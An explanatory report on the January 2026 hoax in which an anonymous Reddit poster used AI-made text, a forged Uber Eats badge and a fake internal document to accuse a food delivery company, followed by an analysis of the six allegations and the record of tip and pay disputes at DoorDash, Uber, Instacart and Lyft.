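# The AI-generated Reddit hoax about a food delivery company (January 2026)

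## What happened between 2 and 7 January 2026

On Friday 2 January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user published a 586-word confession under the name Trowaway_whistleblow. The poster claimed to be a software engineer at a large food delivery company, which they did not name, and accused it of cheating its drivers and customers. Tens of thousands of people upvoted the post, and some news outlets repeated its claims. DoorDash and Uber Eats, two large American delivery services, denied that it was about them. When reporters asked for proof, the poster sent a picture of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page report that looked like an internal Uber document. Both were forgeries made with AI tools, and by Monday 5 January reporters at Hard Reset, The Verge and Platformer had exposed them. The poster's identity remains unknown.

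### Reddit, Signal, delivery pay and AI tools

Reddit is a collection of message boards called subreddits, each with its own topic and rules. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, counts 90 million daily users and thousands of volunteer moderators, who enforce the rules and can remove posts. Upvotes from readers make a post more visible, so a post that gathers them quickly can reach the site's front page, where people who have never visited its subreddit can see it. The poster chose r/confession, where people own up to things, usually without giving their names.

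Reddit does not require users to prove who they are. People with something sensitive to say often post from a throwaway, an account they plan to use briefly and then abandon. The name Trowaway_whistleblow includes a misspelling of the word. A real whistleblower would be expected to use a new account, but a new account also has no history for readers to check.

The poster talked to reporters mostly on Signal, a messaging app that encrypts messages so only the people in the conversation can read them. Reporters often use it with confidential sources. Fortune's *Uber's Use of Encrypted Messaging App Wickr May Set Legal Precedents* (2017) groups Signal with other apps that offer anonymity and can automatically delete every copy of a message. Someone who closes a Signal account is very hard to reach again.

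Delivery app drivers accept or decline each order individually, and their pay for it consists mainly of base pay from the company and the customer's tip. DoorDash sets base pay according to the time, distance and "desirability" of an offer, and passes the whole tip to the driver on top (DoorDash, 2026). An older KQED report, *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike*, puts base pay at $2 to $10 or more. On an order with $2.50 in base pay and a $5 tip, the customer supplies two thirds of what the driver earns, so drivers watch the split closely. The post accused the company of cutting base pay whenever its software expected a generous tip.

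A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that writes in reply to instructions. A user can ask one for an angry confession in the voice of an engineer, or for a technical paper with formulas and section headings. AI image tools create pictures from instructions and can also alter photographs, for instance by putting a different company's logo on a card. Google released a particularly capable one, Nano Banana Pro, in November 2025. Tekendra Parmar's article for Business Insider, whose text appears in newscontroller's *The DoorDash Deep Throat scam lays bare our new era of untruthiness* (2026), describes the tool's output as nearly impossible to detect as fake. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, received both the forged report and the forged badge. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, he estimated that a person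 could now produce such a report within minutes and such a badge within seconds.

### Friday 2 January: the post

The poster claimed to be drunk and angry, and to be writing from a "burner" laptop on a library's Wi-Fi because of a strict non-disclosure agreement. The main allegation was that the company kept a hidden "desperation score" that rated how badly each driver needed the money.

Alex Bitter of Business Insider exchanged messages with the poster that same Friday and over the weekend, according to the article that newscontroller copied. The poster would not give a name, even privately for verification, and would not talk on the phone. They did send files, which Bitter ran through AI-writing detectors. The detectors rated the files as very likely AI-generated. Bitter asked more questions and got no reply.

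The poster seems to have refused other newsrooms in the same way. A day later, the poster complained to Newton that most of the news organisations they had been in contact with wanted more personal information than the poster would risk giving. This claim comes from a hoaxer, but it is consistent with Bitter's experience.

### Saturday 3 January: the denials and the badge

DoorDash answered first. The post had not named the company, but many commenters had guessed that it was DoorDash. Its chief executive, Tony Xu, replied on X to a screenshot of the post, writing "This is not DoorDash" and adding that anyone at the company who tolerated such a culture would be fired. DoorDash also published a point-by-point rebuttal on its website.

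Accounts differ on when Xu wrote. Pringle (2026), in *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim that a major delivery app gives drivers*, and Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) both reproduce the message with the date Saturday 3 January. The Business Insider article puts the reply at "midnight on Sunday", which is a small difference if it means the midnight between Saturday and Sunday. Saturday is the better date because DoorDash's rebuttal, also dated 3 January, already refers to Xu's statement.

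Andrew Macdonald, the Uber executive responsible for Uber Eats, followed with a flat denial on X and said he suspected someone had made the whole thing up. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) confirms that Xu spoke before Macdonald but doesn't date Macdonald's message. Restaurant Business' *A dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes a nerve* reported that Grubhub, another delivery company, also denied any connection.

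Newton found the post that weekend and messaged the poster on Reddit, giving a Signal contact. The poster replied on Signal nine minutes later. They chatted for about half an hour, mostly about the poster's wish to stay anonymous, and Newton explained that some proof of identity was necessary. The poster proposed an employee badge with the name hidden, then sent a picture of what looked like an Uber Eats card. Newton asked for something more, and the poster expressed fear of getting caught but agreed to look. Newton does not give the day of this exchange, but the next message came "the following morning", which was a Sunday.

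### Sunday 4 January: the document

That message included the AllocNet-T document, an 18-page report dated October 2024 and marked confidential on every page. It supposedly came from a behavioural economics division at Uber, and it backed up every allegation in the post. Newton at first believed it was genuine.

The poster then pressed Newton, saying that other reporters also had the document and asking when the story would come out. Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help explain the document, and the poster replied, "Not really." Newton then uploaded the badge image to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can detect the hidden watermark that Google's AI tools leave in images they make. Gemini found the watermark. Newton told the poster that the conversation could not continue without a name and a LinkedIn profile. "Thats ok. Bye," the poster wrote, and deleted the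 Signal account a few hours later.

Alex Shultz, who writes for the newsletter Hard Reset, also received a supposed internal Uber document over Signal. The poster deleted the account soon after Shultz began to question whether the document was genuine. Elissa Welle, a reporter for The Verge, received the badge over Signal, and the chat later displayed a notice that the other person was no longer using the app. The reporting does not give the day of either exchange, but both must have taken place before the articles appeared at the start of the week.

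### Monday 5 January: the exposures

The Verge must have published Welle's article by Monday 5 January, because the text, which appears in techyes' *That viral Reddit post about food delivery apps was an AI scam* (2026), carries a correction with that date. The article describes the post as "four days" old, which fits Monday only if Friday counts as the first day. The first version, which Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* quotes, relied on Gemini's remarks about how the badge looked. In the correction, The Verge replaced these with the result of the watermark check.

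Shultz's report for Hard Reset probably also came out by Monday, since the corrected article in The Verge cites it. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes the report's main finding, that the allegations were fabricated and that the poster had sent journalists an AI-made document, hoping one of them would publish it.

Newton had already announced on Bluesky, a social network, that the badge had failed an AI check. The full account in Platformer came out on Monday, 5 January. *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* (hapticpaper, 2026), an entry in a list of links, records it under that date, and Pringle's Fortune article, published before 7 a.m. New York time the next day, already mentions it. It is hard to establish which of the three publications was first, but the order matters little because each reporter had dealt with the poster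 directly and two of them, Newton and Welle, had checked the badge themselves.

The claims were still spreading on 5 January. *Developer for a major food app whistle blows on Reddit* (2026), an item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, went through the allegations one by one that day and then asked whether any of them were true. It noted that several Reddit commenters already suspected the post was AI-generated.

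### Tuesday 6 January and after

News of the exposure spread unevenly. On Tuesday morning Pringle reported that Platformer had declared the post a hoax, but still called its legitimacy "up for debate" and described the allegations at length. The same day Newton discussed the case on TBPN, a technology talk show. On Wednesday 7 January Jones (2026) treated the deception as established in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, and wrote that some news outlets had lent the allegations credibility before the exposures. By then the story had become one about AI and trust, as it was in Parmar's Business Insider article.

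The post was still up in r/confession when Engadget reported The Verge's findings. PR Daily's *A Reddit hoax went viral. Then DoorDash and Uber Eats fired back*, from the week after the post appeared, reports that moderators had since deleted it. However, Axios described it on 8 January as "not-deleted". The accounts may differ because Reddit takes a post out of the subreddit's listings when moderators remove it, but the page and its comments can stay open to anyone with the link. Only the user who wrote a post can delete it in the strict sense. On balance, the evidence suggests that moderators did remove the post, some time after the first reports exposing it.

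### Who the poster was, and why they did it

A web search in late 2026 found no report naming the poster, though it could have missed a small outlet or a court filing. The people who dealt with the poster in January had no name either, only a Reddit username, some messages, and a Signal account called "Whistleblower" that no longer existed. Unlike the fluent post, the messages were short and full of spelling mistakes. It is not known whether the poster was one person or several, where they lived, or whether they had ever worked for a delivery company.

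Some readers still thought the poster might be a real insider. A Slashdot commenter suggested that an employee afraid of exposure might well have an LLM rewrite a true complaint to disguise their writing style. That is a reasonable explanation of the post's wording, but it does not explain the badge. An Uber engineer could have photographed a real card and covered the name, but the poster sent a picture of a kind of card that Uber says does not exist.

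People who studied the case or dealt with the poster have guessed at the motive, with very different degrees of confidence. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes The Indicator, a newsletter about digital deception, admitted to Platformer to having no idea of the motive, then added, "my assumption is it was just a prank". Mantzarlis also pointed out that Russian influence operations feed journalists false leads to waste their time, but did not claim that this was one, and no evidence ties the poster to any government. Newton also leaned towards a prank. TBPN Digest's *Casey Newton debunks viral Reddit hoax accusing Uber and DoorDash of manipulating* (2026), a summary of the talk-show interview, gives a bored teenager as Newton's most plausible candidate. The case for a prank rests mostly on the lack of evidence for another motive. None of the reporters described a request for money, and the poster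 left without arguing once Newton asked for a name.

Shultz was much more definite, writing in Hard Reset that the post "was intended to defame Uber Eats". This claim has real support, since both forgeries pointed to Uber and the poster pressed Newton about a publication date. But the post did not name a company, and much of the public suspicion fell on DoorDash, which is an odd result for a campaign against Uber. The poster also sent Newton the forgeries only after being asked for proof, and a prankster who needed a badge would have had to pick some company. The evidence shows that by the weekend the poster wanted reporters to publish false claims about Uber, but not that the poster wrote the post to harm Uber.

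Newton also raised the possibility that someone had hoped to profit by moving the share price of Uber or DoorDash, or by betting on a prediction market such as Polymarket. According to TBPN Digest, Newton suggested that trading records from those days might answer the question, but cited no suspicious trades. The timing gives little support to the idea of a bet on shares, because the post spread mainly over a weekend, when American stock exchanges are closed, and the exposures followed on the first day they reopened.

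## What the post claimed and whether it made sense

The poster alleged in the title that the app's "Priority Fee" and "Driver Benefit Fee" went entirely to the company rather than to drivers. SanDiegoVille's *A Viral Reddit Confession Has Sparked A DoorDash Boycott And Reignited Fears* (2026) quotes the title in full. The body of the post survives because a reader pasted it into a discussion started by the user TheReturnOfPEB on Lemmy, a network of Reddit-like forums. It contains six allegations, and the poster published no documents, screenshots or names to support them. Readers could only judge whether the story made sense. Programmers debated this at length on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, and some of their objections were much better than others.

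### "Human assets"

The poster claimed to sit in weekly planning meetings where product managers discussed how to squeeze another 0.4% of margin out of drivers. He or she also said the company's databases labelled those drivers "human assets".

A Hacker News user called cadamsdotcom thought the phrase showed that the poster was lying. In a thread reproduced by the website frontpage, the user argued that at most one company would risk such a label, so that company could identify the leaker by checking its recent resignations. A real engineer would therefore have been reckless to include the phrase, but the poster also claimed to be drunk and hoping for a lawsuit, so the argument doesn't show that the phrase was invented.

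In the same thread, a user called heywoods, who claimed to have worked at Uber in its early growth years, recalled that staff there called drivers "supply" and riders "demand". Heywoods doubted that anyone would have chosen a name as careless as "human assets" even then. This comment is more useful because it recalls the terms such a company used, but it comes from another anonymous account and concerns Uber about ten years ago.

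### The $2.99 priority fee

The poster called priority delivery "a total scam". When a customer paid the extra $2.99, the app supposedly changed a boolean (true-or-false) flag in the order record, but the dispatch software, which assigns orders to drivers, ignored it. The poster introduced this claim with "Like I said in the title", although the title was about who received the money and did not mention speed.

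Harry Campbell, founder of The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers, disputed the claim. Drivers often carry several orders on one trip, a practice called batching, and Campbell said customers who pay for priority are guaranteed to get their food first, Restaurant Business reported. In its June 2020 launch announcement, *Introducing Priority Delivery and Restaurant Rewards Programs*, Uber said a priority order should come directly to the customer, with no other Uber Eats delivery before it. DoorDash describes its paid option, Express, similarly.

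The post title's claim about the money doesn't fit Uber's launch terms either. Elite Daily's *Uber Is Launching A Priority Delivery Option To Slash Wait Times* reported a fee of 50 cents to $2, part of which would go to the driver. Uber may have changed those terms since.

Customers on Hacker News mostly sided with Campbell. One, heroprotagonist, estimated that orders without priority had about a two in three chance of waiting behind another delivery, whereas the app's map showed priority orders coming straight from the restaurant. Another user, Nextgrid, pointed out that both sides could be right. At busy times priority moves an order ahead of others on the same trip, but at quiet times the driver has only one order, so the customer pays the same fee for nothing. This is the best defence of the poster's claim, but it supports a much weaker claim than the one in the post.

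A court may yet examine that weaker claim. On 27 July 2026 a customer, Hassan Wright, sued Uber over the words "Direct to you", which appear beside the priority fee at checkout. Mira and Stone (2026) point out in *Why the Uber Eats Priority Fee Lawsuit Is Really About Delivery Technology* that Uber's help page offers only the first drop-off in a batch, which still lets the driver stop for other pickups. Wright also alleges that Uber doesn't tell drivers which orders are priority. Singleton Schreiber, one of his law firms, calls the fee a "sham" in its press release, *Class Action Alleges Uber Eats Misled Millions of Customers*. Levine (2026) reports in *Uber Eats Sued Over “Direct to You” Priority Fee* that no court has ruled on the allegations and that the first case conference is set for 10 December 2026.

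Even if Wright is right about the drivers, that would not confirm the post. An app can put the priority order first on the driver's route without explaining why, and the flag would then work, at least when the driver followed that route. Levine notes that Uber's agreement with its drivers does not require them to follow the suggested route.

### The delay of 5 to 10 minutes

The poster next described an A/B test, in which a company gives two groups of customers different versions of a service and compares the results. The company allegedly delayed ordinary orders by 5 to 10 minutes, rather than speeding up priority ones, so that priority would "feel" faster. The poster wrote that management loved the results and that the company made millions.

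This is hard to reconcile with the claim about the flag. If the dispatch software ignores the flag, it can't delay only the orders without one. A different program could have read the flag first and held ordinary orders for a few minutes before passing them on, but then the flag would have had an effect. According to TBPN Digest's summary, Newton made a similar point on TBPN, that the fee does buy a benefit if the company slows down everyone else.

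Suppose a delivery normally takes 35 minutes, and during the test an ordinary order takes 40 to 45 minutes while a priority order still takes 35. The priority customer gets the food no sooner than before the test, which may be all the poster meant by "It does nothing to speed you up." But delaying ordinary orders, though a nasty way to sell an upgrade, would still mean that a customer who paid for priority got the food 5 to 10 minutes earlier than with an ordinary order.

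Hacker News users also argued about how the delay would affect drivers. One thought the story didn't make sense because drivers would either sit idle while the company held orders back, wasting much of its capacity, or be free to take priority orders sooner, which is the service customers had paid for.

Another user replied that a delay only shifts the queue. If each of a driver's 50 deliveries in a shift is delayed by 5 minutes, the driver loses 5 minutes in total rather than 250. The first delivery starts and finishes 5 minutes late, but by then the second is ready, so the driver goes straight on to it. After the start of the shift, as many orders leave the queue each hour as enter it, so drivers stay as busy as before. A company that pays by the delivery would lose almost nothing.

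The second user was right, provided the company delays the order before a driver takes it. If drivers had to wait at the restaurant each time, the 250 minutes would be a real loss. The restaurant would also have to start cooking later, or the food would go cold on the counter.

The first user had a better argument about the scheme's purpose. Customers would notice the contrast only if they had switched between ordinary and priority delivery several times, and a short experiment on some customers would give them little chance to do that. The user thought a dishonest company would find it simpler to offer real priority at first and then slowly reduce it to nothing.

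The company could also lose customers by slowing deliveries. UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper on nearly 41,000 meal deliveries in Hangzhou, China, by researchers including Huan Zheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Customers placed nearly three fewer orders the month after an order came 10 minutes later than promised, but only 0.74 more after one came 10 minutes early. A company could avoid some of this loss by adding the delay to the promised time, so the finding makes the scheme look risky but doesn't rule it out.

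The poster claimed that the company delayed non-priority orders by 5 to 10 minutes. Elite Daily reported in 2020 that Uber's priority option would take the same amount off the estimated delivery time. Someone inventing the test could have turned that advertised saving into a delay, but the match could also be a coincidence, since 5 to 10 minutes is an obvious guess for a short delay.

### The desperation score

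The poster said the desperation score was the main reason for quitting. If a driver usually logged on at 10 p.m. and instantly accepted every $3 order, the software would supposedly tag them as "High Desperation" and stop showing them well-paid orders. It would give the good tips to "casual" drivers to keep them interested.

The poster explained the reasoning with a question, asking why the company would pay a driver $15 for a run if they are desperate enough to do it for $6. That describes personalised pay, in which the company saves $9 by offering the desperate driver less for the same run. But the poster had just described hiding the $15 order from that driver, which saves the company nothing on the order because another driver gets the $15. If most of the $15 is a tip, most of it was never the company's money anyway. The company would gain from hiding orders only if good orders stopped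 casual drivers from leaving. A company could use both methods, but the poster treated them as one, despite claiming to have watched the code going into use for about eight months.

Most of the argument on Hacker News was about the name "desperation score". One user saw no chance that an American business would use it, given all the training in careful corporate language. Others replied that staff use blunter words among themselves than in public. The user jordanb, in the thread on frontpage, thought the measure itself plausible but expected a blander label, such as "commitment". The objection to the name is therefore fairly weak, since an angry employee might well replace a bland official label with an honest one. However, the poster put the term in quotation marks and never suggested it was a nickname.

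### The $1.50 fee

The fifth allegation concerned a $1.50 charge, called a "Regulatory Response Fee" or "Driver Benefits Fee", that the poster said had appeared on bills after new labour laws. The poster claimed the money went through an internal cost centre called "Policy Defense" into a "slush fund" for lobbying against drivers' unions. DoorDash has admitted charging a Regulatory Response Fee in some places but says the fee covers the cost of complying with local rules.

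One Hacker News user thought this was the biggest warning sign in the post. They argued that a backend engineer, who works on the servers and databases behind an app, might know the number of the account that received a fee but would be unlikely to know that the account paid for lobbying. Several people disagreed. One had written tests for a cryptocurrency trading platform and had learned from its auditors that, contrary to what managers had said at the job interview, most of its income came from lending out customers' deposits.

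The wording is a bigger problem than the access. A cost centre is an accounting label that a company uses to group its spending, but the poster wrote that the fee "feeds directly into it", as if it were a pot that collected the money. An engineer could easily make this mistake, but it matters here because once a fee joins the rest of a company's income, it is very hard to say which dollar paid for lobbying and which for compliance. To know that this fee paid for lobbying, the poster would have needed to see a budget linking the two, and did not claim to have seen one.

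### The tip example

The last allegation was "Tip Theft 2.0". The company supposedly predicted how much a customer would tip and cut the driver's base pay to match. Its software would offer $2 in base pay if it predicted a $10 tip, and $8 if the customer tipped nothing, "just to get the food moved".

With the tip, the driver receives $10 + $2 = $12. Without it, the driver receives $8. The customer has paid $10 more, but the driver is only $4 better off, because the company pays $2 instead of $8 and saves $6. So 60% of the tip benefits the company. The poster concluded that the customer's generosity "isn't rewarding the driver", which is an exaggeration even on these figures, since the driver still gains $4.

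The example also confuses a predicted tip with an actual one. The $2 offer depends on the software's prediction, but the $8 offer depends on what the customer actually does. The company has no need to predict a tip it already knows. If it has to set base pay before it knows the tip, its prediction will sometimes be wrong, and the poster's figures then give four possible results.

| Predicted tip | Actual tip | Base pay | Driver receives |
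|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $2 | $12 |
| $0 | $0 | $8 | $8 |
| $10 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| $0 | $10 | $8 | $18 |

The last row shows why some readers took the post as a reason to tip in cash. Software that learned only from tips in the app would classify a customer who always tipped in cash as one who never tipped, so the driver would get the full base pay plus the $10 tip.

The scheme would not break delivery companies' promise to give drivers 100% of their tips, though some Hacker News users raised that promise as an objection. The driver in the first row still gets the whole $10, and the company gains by paying less itself. One user thought the prediction made the story more credible, because it looked like a way around a California law against using tips to cover wages. The arithmetic of this allegation is the soundest of the six, but DoorDash directly denies it, saying that it sets base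 pay without looking at the tip.

### Doubts about the poster

Many readers found the opening lines suspicious. The poster claimed to be using library Wi-Fi and a burner laptop as precautions, but then wrote "I don't care anymore" and "I put in my two weeks yesterday". An employer could have identified the poster by checking which engineers had resigned that day. Platformer quotes Nabeel Qureshi, one of the early doubters, asking whether anyone knew a software engineer who would use library Wi-Fi for security.

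The date is odd for another reason. If the poster wrote on 2 January, the resignation they said they had handed in "yesterday" fell on New Year's Day, when few people give notice. SanDiegoVille dates the post to 1 January, which would make the resignation more ordinary but would mean the poster was using a library's Wi-Fi on a public holiday. Both are possible, since people can resign by email and library Wi-Fi often reaches the car park.

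Defenders replied that drunk, exhausted people are careless. Some on Lemmy, Hacker News and Slashdot also suggested that the poster might have lied about the resignation date to throw the company off. A sensible whistleblower might well do that. But a Slashdot commenter objected that conspiracy theories work the same way, treating consistent details as proof of the story and inconsistent ones as proof of a cover-up. Accepting the false-date explanation also means accepting that the poster lies about checkable facts, which gives readers less reason to trust the rest.

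A more serious doubt was whether one engineer could have known about everything in the post, which covered dispatch, experiments, driver ratings, fee accounting, lobbying and pay. One Hacker News user could believe each claim separately but not that a single person had seen it all. In the thread on frontpage, a user called sublinear argued that even naive start-ups don't discuss profit margins with developers, who don't need to know about them. Jordanb had never worked anywhere like that and said managers always explain what a feature is for, because engineers build it badly otherwise. Jordanb added that engineers building something harmful will eventually hear a colleague describe it that way. Another user, who had worked at a company similar to the poster's, recalled having access to all its code and planning documents despite holding no special rank. The replies are fairly convincing on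 access, but they don't explain why every scheme the poster came across was a scandal and none was dull, half-finished or a failure.

Others wanted evidence. A Lemmy user called bilouba thought it very likely that the poster was lying and noted that Edward Snowden, who exposed American government surveillance in 2013, had handed over documents. A Hacker News user objected that publishing evidence would help the company sue, and said the poster should give it to a journalist instead. Another Hacker News user made the sceptics' case with a joke, claiming to know the poster as a colleague and a compulsive liar and adding convincing office details. The user then admitted to having made it all up, but asked readers not to let that discredit the rest.

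Some readers also thought the writing was too clean. A Slashdot commenter who had experience writing angry complaints expected far more mistakes from a drunk author, and sceptics on Reddit noticed that the poster's replies to comments were in much worse English than the post. SanDiegoVille reported that by 4 January readers had run the text through AI-text detectors.

Hacker News also raised an innocent explanation, that a real insider had used an LLM as a disguise. This would explain both the polish and the clumsy replies, but it would also weaken one of the main arguments for believing the post, that it sounded as if an engineer had written it. If an LLM wrote the sentences, it could also have invented details such as the boolean flag, the sprint meetings and the term "human assets".

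## Why the claims were believable: the record on delivery pay

DoorDash once used customers' tips to reduce what it paid its drivers, so the tip allegation is the closest of the six to something a delivery company has done. The matter was still recent in New York when the post appeared. Drivers there had until 31 December 2025, two days earlier, to claim money from a settlement over it, according to Finger Lakes Daily News' *NY Extends Deadline for DoorDash Settlement Claims* (2025).

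### Tips that covered guaranteed pay

From May 2017 to September 2019, DoorDash showed drivers a guaranteed amount for each order before they accepted it. The company always paid at least $1 of this, but it counted the customer's tip towards the guarantee and paid only what was still missing. *$16.75M DoorDash Settlement with NY AG Ends Investigation* (2025) reproduces the New York Attorney General's examples for an order with a $10 guarantee.

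| Customer's tip | DoorDash pays | Driver receives |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $6 | $4 | $10 |
| $9 | $1 | $10 |
| $11 | $1 | $12 |

DoorDash generally paid the driver $1 or the guaranteed amount minus the tip, whichever was larger. If the guarantee was $10, the first $9 of a tip did not increase the driver's total earnings.

DoorDash's old model was harsher than the scheme in the post. In the poster's example, a $10 tip saved the company $6 and left the driver $4 better off. Under the old model, a $10 tip on a $10 order cut DoorDash's payment from $10 to $1, saving the company $9 and leaving the driver $1 better off. But the old model used the customer's actual tip, whereas the poster's scheme relied on a prediction. DoorDash had also dropped the old model more than six years before the post. This history makes the allegation plausible but doesn't show that any company was doing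 this in 2026.

DoorDash told customers at checkout that its drivers, called Dashers, "will always receive 100 percent of the tip." That was technically true under the old model, and would be under the poster's scheme too. Attorney General Letitia James found that DoorDash had buried its explanation in online documents, and that drivers saw the tip only when it was larger than the guarantee.

James announced the settlement, for $16.75 million, in February 2025. Courthouse News' *DoorDash to pay $16.75 million over stolen tips from delivery drivers* (2025) and Restaurant Dive give the same figure, but Parmar's Business Insider article, in the copy on newscontroller, has $16.65 million, which is probably a slip. Insurance Journal's *DoorDash to Pay $16.8 Million in Back Pay to New York Couriers* (2025) rounds the sum to $16.8 million, which fits only the $16.75 million figure.

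About 63,000 workers could receive an average of about $270 each. New Yorkers placed more than 11 million orders in the period, so the settlement comes to roughly $1.50 an order. DoorDash did not admit the findings. It said it had properly represented how drivers were paid and had stopped using that pay model in 2019.

Two other authorities had already settled with DoorDash over the same practice. Illinois settled for $11.25 million in 2024. Washington, DC, sued in November 2019 and settled a year later for $2.5 million, of which $1.5 million went to drivers, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *AG Racine Reaches $2.5 Million Agreement with DoorDash*. The DC agreement also requires DoorDash to keep tips from affecting base pay, and the New York settlement contains a similar condition. If DoorDash ran the scheme described in the post today, it would be breaking both agreements.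 That is a reason to doubt that it does, but the reason doesn't apply to companies that never signed them.

### Instacart's service fee and the Uber and Lyft deductions

The post's title claimed that fees customers associated with drivers went entirely to the company. There was a precedent at Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Until 2016 its checkout page suggested a 10% tip, which customers could change. Instacart then replaced the tip with a "service fee" that also defaulted to 10% and could be changed, and many customers thought they were still tipping. A customer who left the default in place on $100 of groceries paid a $10 fee, which Instacart kept for its operating expenses.

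Instacart changed the practice in April 2018, and Washington, DC, sued in 2020. The settlement is usually given as $2.54 million, but only $1.8 million of that resolved the claims that Instacart deceived customers. The other $739,057 was sales tax that Instacart had already paid under protest and agreed to stop trying to recover, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *AG Racine Announces Instacart Must Pay $2.54 Million*. The case closely resembles the title claim, except that Instacart's fee did not have "driver" in its name.

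The largest settlement by far is the least relevant to the post. In November 2023 Uber and Lyft, the two big American ride-hailing companies, agreed to pay New York drivers $328 million, with $290 million coming from Uber and $38 million from Lyft (The City, *Uber and Lyft to Pay New York Drivers $328 Million*, 2023). They also agreed to minimum pay and paid sick leave (Izaguirre, *Not only will Uber and Lyft pay $328 million to settle*, 2023). After a three-year investigation, the Attorney General's office alleged that the companies had taken taxes and fees out of drivers' pay that state law required passengers to cover. The case didn't involve tips or food delivery, and the alleged deductions didn't rely on any prediction. The case gave drivers a good reason to distrust Uber's accounts, but it doesn't support any particular allegation in the post.

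### Tips that customers stopped leaving

New York City began enforcing a minimum hourly rate for restaurant delivery workers in December 2023. That same week, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the option to tip to after the customer placed the order. They had also raised customers' fees to help pay for the new rate, and moving the tip made the total at checkout look smaller, according to Insurance Journal's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026). DoorDash said at the time that it needed the change to keep its service affordable.

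The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) published its findings on the change on 13 January 2026, eleven days after the post. DCWP (2026) reported an average tip of $0.76 a delivery on Uber Eats and DoorDash, compared with $2.17 on apps that let customers tip at checkout, and estimated that workers had lost $554 million. The comparison between apps is suggestive but not conclusive, since their customers may tip differently anyway. But tips on the rival apps held steady while tips on Uber Eats and DoorDash fell, which is harder to explain by a difference in customers.

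Better evidence came after 26 January 2026, when a city law required apps to offer a tip before or during checkout again, including an option of at least 10%. Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Apps Have Stolen $550M From Workers By Changing How Customers Tip* (2026) noted that Uber and DoorDash had sued to stop the law. DCWP's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026) reported that the average tip rose from $1.18 a delivery in the four weeks before the law took effect to $2.29 in the four weeks after. It had been $3.66 in November 2023. The department enforces the law and has an interest in its success, but it used data that the companies themselves have to submit, and it is hard to explain by chance why tips nearly doubled within weeks.

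These findings describe a different wrong from the one in the post. The poster said the company took tips that customers had left, whereas in New York customers tipped less or not at all and kept the money. The companies gained indirectly because orders looked cheaper. With the minimum rate, drivers' average earnings including tips still rose from $10.48 an hour in December 2023 to $27.32 by July 2026. But a driver who had seen tips disappear after a redesign had some reason to believe that engineers at these companies think about how to hold down pay.

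### Pay set driver by driver

The desperation score is part of a larger argument about whether apps offer each worker the least he or she will accept. Dubal (2023) gave the practice its usual name in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, drawing on several years of fieldwork among drivers organising for better conditions. CBS News' *How companies get inside gig workers' heads with "algorithmic wage discrimination"* compares it to how online shops vary prices based on what they think a customer will pay.

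In a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2023), Uber denied personalising fares to individual drivers and said it did not consider a driver's acceptance rate, total earnings or earlier trips when calculating them. Lyft called Dubal's paper biased and said it relied on cherry-picked data.

Interviews with drivers can't show what the software calculates. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2025), by Jyotsana Kala, a doctoral student in economics at the University of California, Irvine, comes closest to testing the idea. It studies Uber's move to algorithmic pay in 2022 by comparing how drivers' results changed as the new system arrived at different times. Pay became more personalized and more unequal, and earnings per trip fell, with a larger fall for drivers who rejected fewer offers. Kala thinks this is consistent with software that learns each driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay the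 driver will take, from past acceptances and rejections.

That is very close to the poster's account of a driver who instantly accepts every $3 order and is then offered worse work. If Kala's explanation is right, it also contradicts Uber's 2023 statement. But the result is a pattern in pay, which could have other explanations. Drivers who accept nearly everything also accept the trips that others turn down, so if the new system produced more bad offers, their average pay would fall the most even without personal scores. Kala also found shorter waits between trips and lower fares for passengers, benefits that the poster left out.

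A British study suggests the opposite about acceptance. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses records that 258 Uber drivers obtained through their legal right to request their own data. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, a period that includes the introduction of "dynamic pricing" in 2023. Uber had taken a fixed 25% of the fare until then, but afterwards it set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

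Adjusted for inflation, average pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 an hour in the year after the change, counting all the time a driver was logged in and available. On Uber's preferred measure, which leaves out waiting time, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour than before and 21 earned more.

Binns and colleagues then compared the two groups and found no clear difference in hours or experience. Those who had kept or improved their pay tended to accept slightly more offers, whereas under a desperation score they should have been the ones accepting fewer.

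The two studies can both be right, because Kala measured earnings per trip and the British study measured earnings per hour. Suppose an eager driver accepts four $6 offers in an hour and makes $24, while a choosier driver waits for two $10 offers and makes $20. The eager driver earns $4 less per trip but more over the hour.

The drivers in the British study volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers' data rights, so they may have been unhappier with Uber than most drivers. Binns and colleagues also say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of other changes at the time, such as those in passenger demand and the number of drivers. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, draws a stronger conclusion from the same data, describing dynamic pay as a system that continually probes what rates workers will accept. The data are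 consistent with that description but do not establish it.

Some drivers in the study feared that the app ignored them after they turned down a job, so they felt forced to accept the next one. This is the reverse of the poster's story. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, an interviewee said something closer to the post: workers often complain that newcomers get more orders and better pay than experienced colleagues. This matches the claim that companies give good orders to casual drivers to keep them interested, but it is one person's account of what others complain about.

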